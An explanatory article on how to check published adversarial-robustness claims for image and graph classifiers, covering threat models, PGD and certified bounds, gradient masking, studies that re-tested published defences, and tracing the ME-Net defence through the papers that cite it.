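# Checking published adversarial-robustness claims: citation tracking, leaderboards and reproducibility

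## What a reported robustness figure claims

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. A defence is anything meant to keep the model accurate on such inputs, such as a training method, an extra component in front of the model, or a detector. Researchers who propose a defence usually report the model's accuracy under their own attacks. When other researchers attack the defence harder, that accuracy often falls, sometimes to zero. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public benchmark of defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues put the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3,000 papers in 2021. They also wrote that it is often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only make the usual attacks fail.

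Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the standard illustration. They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed which direction of change in each pixel value would increase the classifier's error, then moved each value by .007 in that direction. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person because .007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

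Their explanation is that many tiny changes to the inputs add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs and an average magnitude of 0.01, a change of 0.007 per input raises the output by 7.

### The threat model

A claim that a model withstands slightly changed inputs can't be tested until "slightly" has a number. That number is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker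 has the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they also fool the target. In both cases, Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to assume that the defence's algorithm stays secret.

Capability is where the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, comes in. It limits the size of the change $\delta$, and researchers mostly measure size in one of two norms:

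$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Croce and colleagues use budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over 0.5. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is nearly sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. A model can therefore resist attacks within one budget and fail against attacks within the other.

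If the perturbation budget is large enough, a high robustness figure must be wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

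(Real attackers don't restrict themselves to ℓ∞ balls, and nobody much pretends that they do. Carlini and colleagues defend the simplification on the ground that it is precise, and that a model which fails this test will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.)

### Robust accuracy and the search for counterexamples

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For a classifier $f$, test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes:

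$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

No change at all is also an allowed change, so an ordinary mistake on the original image counts against the model, and robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. The difficulty is in the words "for every". Croce and colleagues note that computing the quantity exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the network grows. In practice researchers look for counterexamples, and the tool they reach for first is projected gradient descent, PGD. In ℓ∞ its update is

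$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_B\bigl(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_t,y))\bigr)$$

where $L$ is a loss (a measure of how badly the model does on the correct label $y$), $\alpha$ is the step size, $B$ is the set of all images within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and $\Pi_B$ is the projection back into that set. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set the procedure out as follows, in substance:

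1. Start from a random point in $B$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has left its permitted range back to the edge of the range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then look at the label.

With $\varepsilon=8$ and $\alpha=2$, a pixel whose value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123, three upward steps would take it to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. The panda came from a single step of this kind, without the random start. In ℓ2, the step follows the gradient, scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks the change as a whole.

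Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to test networks and to train them on attacked inputs, which is called adversarial training. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, with the same weights, images and perturbation budget. For at least 4% of the images, therefore, an adversarial example existed within the budget but the seven-step attack failed to find it.

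Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack succeeds on an image, the altered image proves that the model isn't robust there, but a failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. Running several attacks tightens the bound, provided that an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two attacks that each leave a model at 60% could together leave it at 20%.

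Failed attacks are some evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients of the loss would do much better, but conceded that PGD might miss isolated points with higher loss. Random trials without a gradient are far weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million of them have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

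### Bounds from below

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy. They try to prove, for a given input, that no allowed change alters the label, and the bound is the share of inputs with such a proof. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does this by rewriting the whole network as a set of linear constraints. The method handles units that output the larger of their input and zero, and uses a variable restricted to 0 or 1 to record which case holds for each unit. A solver then searches for an image within the budget for which some wrong class scores higher than the right one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if none exists, the input is provably safe.

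For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues got an answer for every test image. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% and proofs for all the rest, which fixes robust accuracy at 95.62% with nothing left to dispute. Usually the solver runs out of time on some inputs. Suppose that out of 1,000 images 600 have proofs, 250 have known adversarial examples, and 150 remain undecided. Robust accuracy then lies somewhere between 60% and 75%. (Papers on certification often state bounds on error instead. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) gives the conversion: 100% minus the upper bound on error is the lower bound on robustness.)

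People still rely on attacks when certificates are available, mainly because proofs take a lot of computation and give low robustness figures. Croce and colleagues exclude certificates from their benchmark because they often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) puts the current best CIFAR-10 result under attack at 74%, and no certificate backs that figure. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a certificate covers only a specific set of test examples and leaves open what happens on any other image.

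### What a later attack can change

Most published figures rest on attacks alone. A later researcher can lower such a figure with one successful attack, but no number of failed attacks will prove it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does. A successful attack is also easy to check. Anyone with the model can feed it the altered images, read off the labels and measure the distances. Tramèr and colleagues offered adversarial examples or code to the researchers whose defences they had attacked, so that those researchers could run this check.

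The later attack has to stay within the original threat model. If the claim is robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues would not count an ℓ∞ attack as a break, however instructive, because nobody claimed robustness to it. But a defender can't fairly object to the new attack using more computing time, such as 1,000 steps instead of 100, since almost any realistic attacker who could run 100 steps could also run 1,000.

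The number to cite for a model is its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has so far produced. If a valid attack reduces a claimed 99% to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want every later comparison to use 80%, and they call the original result wrong. They counted about ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-tested earlier defences, so a figure may be unrefuted only because nobody has re-tested the defence.

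### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD follows the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it can be illustrated in one dimension. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "day" when its brightness $x$, between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.55, using the sign of the score $s(x)=x-0.55$. A daytime photograph has brightness 0.58, and the budget is 0.05. The slope of $s$ is 1, so PGD lowers the brightness to reduce the score. Starting from the photograph itself, with steps of 0.02, it goes to 0.56 and then to 0.54, where the label flips to "night".

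Now the defender rounds brightness to one decimal place before computing the score. Values from 0.55 up to 0.65 round to 0.6 and get the label "day", while values just below 0.55 round to 0.5 and get "night". Apart from the exact borderline, every photograph keeps the label it had before, and 0.54 is as adversarial as ever. But the rounded function is flat everywhere except at its jumps. Its gradient at 0.58 is zero, PGD adds zero at every step, and after any number of steps the photograph counts as robust. (A random start would land below 0.55 one time in five here. An image with thousands of pixel values offers no such luck.)

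The attacker can repair the attack with a one-line change, keeping the rounding when computing the score but treating its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. PGD then reaches 0.54 as before. Athalye and colleagues call the general technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Where a component has no usable gradient, the attacker substitutes the gradient of a similar smooth function. A black-box attacker could also have found 0.54 by trying a few values and reading the labels. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so when black-box attacks do better against a defence, it is probably because the white-box attack has stalled on a masked gradient.

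An attacker who looks at the rounding step and works around it is running an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence after its designers have fixed every detail. Carlini and colleagues think an evaluation that lacks an adaptive attack is of very limited use, because existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on existing defences. Reusing an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence doesn't help much either. Tramèr and colleagues found that this is common, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need fresh tuning each time.

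### A complete claim, and two ways to check it

Athalye and colleagues give an example of how to state a robustness claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. This specifies the threat model and the accuracy. Checking the claim also requires the exact model, the test data and the attack configuration (all the settings of the attack run). The CIFAR-10 result of Mądry and colleagues illustrates the full set of details.

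| What the claim must state | The CIFAR-10 figure of Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Model weights | One adversarially trained network |
| Data | CIFAR-10 evaluation set |
| Threat model | White-box, any wrong label, ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale |
| Attack configuration | PGD from a random start, 20 steps of size 2 |
| Figure | 45.8% (87.3% without attack) |

The weights belong on the list because a description of the training method doesn't determine the model. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varied widely between networks that differed only in their training seed, with a standard deviation larger than almost every improvement reported in the 11 papers it surveyed. A retrained copy is a different model, so its figure may differ even if nobody made a mistake.

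The attack configuration in the table describes how the defender gathered the evidence. It isn't part of the claim, which covers every attack that the threat model allows. A reproduction repeats the same test on the same model to check whether it gives the same number. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the code, the weights or the reporting. A re-evaluation tests the claim itself by using a stronger attack under the same threat model, and it is called a break when it brings the figure far below the published one.

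Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated thermometer encoding, a defence that Buckman and colleagues published in 2018. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like rounding, this has no useful gradient, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack for such inputs, trained a network against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the same attack and also got 80%. When they used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps close to 50% at that budget, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack. The original evaluation had already shown signs of a problem, because adversarial examples transferred from a different model cut accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% measured under the supposedly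 stronger white-box attack.

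## Studies that re-test many published defences

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked in one paper. Much of the evidence on how published claims hold up comes from studies like this, in which one group re-tests several defences published by others. The five main studies, published between 2017 and 2023, cover 48 defences.

### Detectors in 2017, conference papers in 2018

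In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose this kind of defence. Detectors flag adversarial examples for rejection instead of trying to label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers: one who didn't know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it had been trained but not the resulting parameters. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed. Against the attacker who knew everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

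Carlini and Wagner measured the average ℓ2 size of the smallest successful change they could find. A working detector should increase it. Grosse and colleagues had given a classifier of handwritten digits an eleventh class for adversarial examples, and in the re-test it caught 98.5% of the images made by an attacker unaware of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-class network directly, every attack succeeded, and the average change grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. A detector by Feinman and colleagues checks whether the network's internal features for an image resemble those of training images with the same label. It raised the average on digits to 3.81, about the size at which people start to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals.

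Some of the defences' apparent success came from the test data. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found a statistical difference between real and adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the borders of MNIST images, where the pixels are nearly always exactly zero until an attack changes them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 images, which have no such border.

Even a tailored attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Another of the ten detectors runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off, and flags an image if the answers vary too much. It still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They found that the loss function was poorly suited to gradient descent and switched to a different approach. If they had stopped at the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly sound.

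In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences in papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out two with proofs of robustness and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. The researchers' attacks circumvented six of those seven completely and one partially.

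The defences masked gradients in different ways. Thermometer encoding has a step with no usable gradient. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image by random amounts before classifying it, so the gradient for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. They reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over the random choices at every step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, first uses a long procedure to move the image towards ones that a generative model rates as more probable. Gradients computed back through such a long procedure tend to vanish or explode. An attack that skipped the procedure when computing the gradient reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from a claimed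 46% to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues counted each added component by itself, so they list thermometer encoding among the six defences they broke completely, although the version combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack. They broke Defense-GAN, which uses a similar idea to PixelDefend, only partially, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

Both claims that held up were for adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, about what they had reported. Na and colleagues had claimed 16% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 for a variant called cascade adversarial training, and the re-test measured 15%. Their claim held up partly because it was so low. The method of Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70% accuracy at the same budget.

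### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020 researchers were following the advice to attack their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were therefore robust, they chose thirteen that illustrated different ideas, all accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS (the three main machine-learning conferences), and circumvented every one.

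("Nearly all" is a little generous to the thirteen. In their accounts of the individual defences, Tramèr and colleagues report finding no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks for three of them.)

The defences failed for reasons the 2018 study had already described. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, much as earlier defences had done. Its original evaluation approximated the missing gradient but didn't average over the random deletions. With averaging, one model's accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. Verma and Swami built a defence from error-correcting codes, in which a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. They had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey, and had interpreted the shape of their accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. When Tramèr and colleagues bypassed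 the unstable operations, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from 57% to under 5%. They needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defences, and they describe the problem as one of method.

Two of the thirteen are worth following from start to finish, because the original evaluations went wrong in such different ways.

Pang and colleagues (2019) trained several networks together to differ in their predictions for the incorrect classes, so that an image that fooled one would be less likely to fool the others. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that should mask gradients, but they found some of the results odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, compared with 27.8% for a state-of-the-art adversarially trained model. PGD also tended to do worse than the same attack without a random start.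 The likely reason was that the attack used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps went in the same direction.

So they strengthened the same attack. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Running it for 50 steps reduced accuracy to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%, so larger and more numerous steps alone had removed most of the claimed robustness. Further steps made no difference, but three attempts per image reduced accuracy to 7%. For the remaining images they switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and works back towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong labels. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it reduced accuracy to 0%.

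The defence of Yin and colleagues (2020) was a much harder case. They trained one detector for each class to accept genuine images of that class and reject altered images of the others. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. Yin and colleagues had tested the detectors separately and designed an adaptive attack on the whole system. Tramèr and colleagues thought Yin's group "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected the defence to hold.

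The flaw was in the adaptive attack's loss function. The attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was already highest, but only the detector for the classifier's new label determines whether the image is rejected. For example, if the classifier now labels a cat as a dog, the attack may keep raising the truck detector's score while the dog detector still rejects the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class in advance, pushed the classifier to that class and then raised that class's detector score. They did this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of genuine images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defence, where the highest-scoring detector supplies the label, it fell from 55% to 37%.

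They didn't reduce either version's accuracy to zero, but they argued that a stronger attack would gain little more, because the design is simple and doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. Still, 37% accuracy is lower than plain adversarial training achieves.

### Defences that adapt, and defences for graphs

Some defences run an optimisation on each image before labelling it, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10. It also measured the underlying networks without the optimisation, which makes the results unusually easy to interpret.

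| Defence | Reported | Re-test | Network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen and colleagues | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
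| Hwang and colleagues | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for every defence except that of Chen and colleagues, where it is 2/255. All nine figures fell on re-testing, four of them by more than half. Four of the defences made the network less robust. The defence of Yoon and colleagues made an undefended network more robust, but it took 176 times as long to run, and adversarial training improves robustness more.

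Part of the overestimate arose because AutoAttack, a standard test made up of four fixed attacks, returns the original image when it fails. Kang and colleagues had run it on the defended network, and had also run it on the plain network and fed the resulting images to the defended one. The plain network was already fairly robust, so most of the "adversarial" images in the second test were clean photographs. Croce and colleagues repeated that test with a variant of PGD that returns the altered image even when the attack fails, and accuracy was 52.2%, against 60.9% with AutoAttack.

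Some rows are less reliable. Chen and colleagues had published no trained models and left some settings undocumented, and the copy that Croce and colleagues trained reached only 34.5% under the original kind of attack, not 50%. Wu and colleagues had no official code for their defence, so the re-test used a new implementation. Both groups could object, with some justification, that the re-test attacked a different model from theirs.

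Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph using each node's features and the links between nodes, and an attacker adds or deletes links up to a budget. Most designers of defences for these networks still tested them much as people tested image defences before 2017, by computing an attack on an undefended network and reusing the altered graph on the defended one. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences by strategy and picked seven, usually the most cited of each kind, before running any experiment. They also retuned the defences' settings for robustness to avoid dismissing one by accident.

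Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks designed for each defence lowered robustness by 40% on average compared with copied attacks that weren't tailored to it, on a measure that sums accuracy over a range of attack budgets. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary graph network with no defence. The worst case was SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph in a way that filters out many of the links an attacker would insert. They estimated which links would pass the filter, and accuracy on one dataset fell below 24% with 2% of the links changed. They took about three days to produce a first working attack on SVD-GCN, and half an hour for another defence. The 40% can't be used to correct published results directly, because the team ran its own copied attacks for the comparison. They expect that these were, if anything, stronger than the usual kind.

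### A more recent case

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a newer defence that classifies an image by combining predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several noisy resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Using standard adaptive attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

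Researchers already had reason to be wary of ensembles. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) had found that combining several weak defences gives little more protection than each gives alone, and three of the thirteen defences of 2020 were also ensembles. Carlini also found masked gradients in Sabre, another defence from 2024, and broke it. Two cases can't establish how often recent defences fail, but new papers were still making the mistake of 2018 six years later.

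Re-evaluations can also contain errors. An earlier version of this one reported wrong results because a bug let the changes to inputs reach ten times the permitted size. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and the claims that rested on it. The defence still lost most of its robustness, but citations of the first version refer to an attack that violated the threat model.

### What a count of breaks can support

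Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they re-tested, but this doesn't give a failure rate for the field because they didn't choose the defences at random. The other re-testing studies didn't either. If the thirteen had been a random sample from a large pool, the result would put the share of breakable defences above 79% with 95% confidence, since $0.79^{13}\approx 0.05$.

Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they initially selected, and Mujkanovic and colleagues also fixed their list in advance. This rules out dropping defences that resisted attack, but it doesn't make the lists representative. Tramèr and colleagues skipped any defence they thought would fail in the same way as one already chosen. They included k-Winners-Take-All, which is designed to make the network's output discontinuous and so spoil its gradients, because its success would have contradicted common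 wisdom. Researchers looking for instructive failures will tend to pick defences like that.

The sample could also be biased the other way, towards better work. All thirteen defences had passed review at a selective conference, and their designers had supplied code publicly or on request, so the average defence paper may well be worse.

The 2018 result of seven out of nine is the closest these studies come to a rate, because Athalye and colleagues covered every paper that met their criteria at one conference. It applies only to that conference and year, when adaptive attacks were still uncommon. Croce and Hein's 2020 AutoAttack study covered over 50 models, but it used the same test on all of them instead of tailoring attacks to each defence.

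"Broken" also covers very different outcomes. Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defences, blends each image with random others before classifying it. Re-testing lowered its accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying network scored without it. For an adversarially trained network with k-Winners-Take-All, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Each counts as one break, but Mixup Inference added almost no robustness, while k-Winners-Take-All removed the robustness that adversarial training would have provided.

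### Why adversarial training held

Adversarial training has the best record in these studies. After its direct test in 2018, it appears mostly as the baseline that other defences fail to beat. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack in 2020, while the same network architecture with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. Five of the nine test-time defences were added to networks that were already robust. Without the added defences, those networks kept between 49.3% and 63.7% under the strongest attacks reported.

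Athalye and colleagues believe that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training holds up because it doesn't mask gradients. It produces an ordinary network with no preprocessing step, and gradient attacks work normally on that network, succeeding on some images and failing on others. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

The protection from adversarial training depends on the attack used during training, so adding another defence can make an adversarially trained network less robust. If the added component stops the training attack from finding strong adversarial examples, the network learns to resist only weak ones. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in several of the combined defences.

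The choice of which defences to test also affects this record. Mujkanovic and colleagues left robust training out of the seven defences they tested, and they note that Tramèr and colleagues had also excluded it, so neither study tried to break the method that had survived in 2018. That method's success was also limited, since a network with 47% accuracy under attack still misclassifies more than half of the images.

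## Following a defence through the papers that cite it

A paper that proposes a defence doesn't change when somebody breaks the defence. Anyone who reads *ME-Net* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) today still finds a claim of up to 55.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and no hint that Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence in February 2020. To learn that, the reader has to search forward, through the papers that cite the original. The search has five steps:

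1. Write down the claim in full, with the model, dataset, threat model, attack configuration, figure and date.
2. Collect the papers that cite it, using more than one index.
3. Sort the citations into background mentions, baselines in tables of results, reused components and re-evaluations.
4. Check that each re-evaluation used the same threat model and the same weights as the claim.
5. For each model, keep the lowest valid robust accuracy and note which paper it came from.

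ME-Net is a good example because almost every step involves some difficulty and researchers kept using it as a baseline for years.

### The claim and its date

ME-Net deletes pixels at random and then reconstructs the image. Yang and colleagues reasoned that the deletion destroys the fine structure of an attacker's changes but leaves enough of the picture's broad structure to reconstruct it. They treated each image as a table of numbers and filled in the missing entries by matrix estimation, which can also predict missing film ratings. Matrix estimation works when a few patterns account for most of the table, and they found that fewer than five patterns do so in 90% of CIFAR-10 images.

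The ME-Net paper makes several claims about accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a white-box attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack was 1,000 steps of PGD with an approximate gradient for the reconstruction. With ordinary training, ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy. With adversarial training, it kept 52.8% on ResNet-18 and 55.1% on a wider network. These three models fill in the pixels by nuclear-norm minimisation, which is slow. A model that uses a much faster method, universal singular value thresholding (USVT), kept 51.9%. Each of these four models needs its own line in the record.

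Copying a single row from the paper can produce an unintended claim. One table lists nuclear-norm ME-Net at 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 52.8% under white-box attack. The 52.8% figure is for adversarial training, and Yang and colleagues report elsewhere that the adversarially trained model classifies only 85.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The row therefore seems to combine results from two networks, neither of which achieves both figures.

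The publication date needs checking too. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, says ME-Net was published in December 2019, two months before it was broken. ME-Net was actually public in May 2019 and appeared in that year's ICML proceedings, so its claim stood for about nine months. The error doesn't affect Carlini's argument, but a searcher needs the right dates to know which citing papers could have mentioned the break. A paper from autumn 2019 can't be faulted for repeating the 55.1%, because the defence had not yet been broken.

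A paper can circulate as a preprint long before a journal or conference publishes it, which makes it harder to date. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of attacks on models that use spreadsheet-like data, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) date each paper from its first preprint, and the same rule suits defences.

### Collecting the citing papers

Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex each list the papers that cite a given paper. Their results differ because they draw on different collections of journals, conference proceedings and preprints, so a searcher should merge the lists and remove duplicates.

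Indexes can return very different numbers of records for the same query. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran one keyword query in three indexes and got 3,113 records from Google Scholar, 657 from Scopus and 159 from Web of Science. These raw counts exaggerate the gap in useful papers. Morshed and colleagues report removing 3,647 duplicates, which left 282 records. Scopus and Web of Science together supplied only 816 records, so even if all of them repeated Google Scholar records, at least 2,831 of the removed records must have been repeats within Google Scholar. That number is surprisingly high, and the filter may also have removed records that weren't duplicates.

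Dyrmishi and colleagues give a better idea of what a second method of searching adds. They queried four databases, found 853 different papers and kept 22 after screening. Then they followed citations in both directions from those 22 papers and added the top 100 results from Google Scholar. This produced 102 more candidates, of which they kept 31. So more than half of the final 53 papers were missing from the selection that the database search had produced. (They don't report how many of the 31 came from citations and how many from Google Scholar. Their subject was attacks, too, and a search for papers citing one defence is a narrower task.)

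Someone tracing a defence should be less strict about where a paper appeared than review writers often are. Morshed and colleagues accepted only papers from reputable journals and conference proceedings. That rule would exclude a re-evaluation available only as a preprint, even though anybody with the model can check its adversarial examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues included preprints and found that some of the most cited papers in their area were available only in that form.

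### Sorting the citations

Readers can quickly set aside most background mentions. For example, the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains ME-Net's masking and reconstruction and presents the protective effect as its designers' claim. It gives no robustness figure for ME-Net, so it can't repeat a wrong one.

Baselines need more attention because old figures get repeated there. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (May 2020) compares a new defence with ME-Net and several others that preprocess the image. It acknowledges that stronger attacks had broken these defences "partially or entirely", but only as a group, so the reader can't tell how much ME-Net's robustness dropped. The comparison also uses an ℓ∞ budget for some results and an ℓ2 budget for others. The new defence's best figure,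 58%, is for ℓ2, so it can't be compared with ME-Net's ℓ∞ claims.

In March 2021, thirteen months after the break, Chernyak, Raj and colleagues compared their training method with ME-Net's original figures in *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*. They don't mention the break in the main text or the reference list. The old figures made their method look worse on CIFAR-10, where their best network kept 51.9% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with the 55.9% they credited to ME-Net. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one of their networks beat ME-Net by 74.2% to 69.8%. Neither comparison is very informative, because the ME-Net figures come from attacks that didn't average over its random deletions.

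Chernyak and colleagues also used the ME-Net paper in a way that the four categories don't quite cover. They needed an SVHN figure for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, who hadn't tested on SVHN. They took one from the ME-Net paper, for which Yang and colleagues had retrained the method on that dataset. The break of ME-Net doesn't affect that figure, so a searcher has to check which figure a citing paper takes as well as which paper it cites.

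Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, a paper from July 2021, use ME-Net as a baseline at 55.1%. In their review of earlier defences they explain that attackers can defeat random transformations by averaging over them, and shortly afterwards they describe ME-Net's random deletions without connecting the two. (They do warn that attacks with approximated gradients break most defences of this general kind.)

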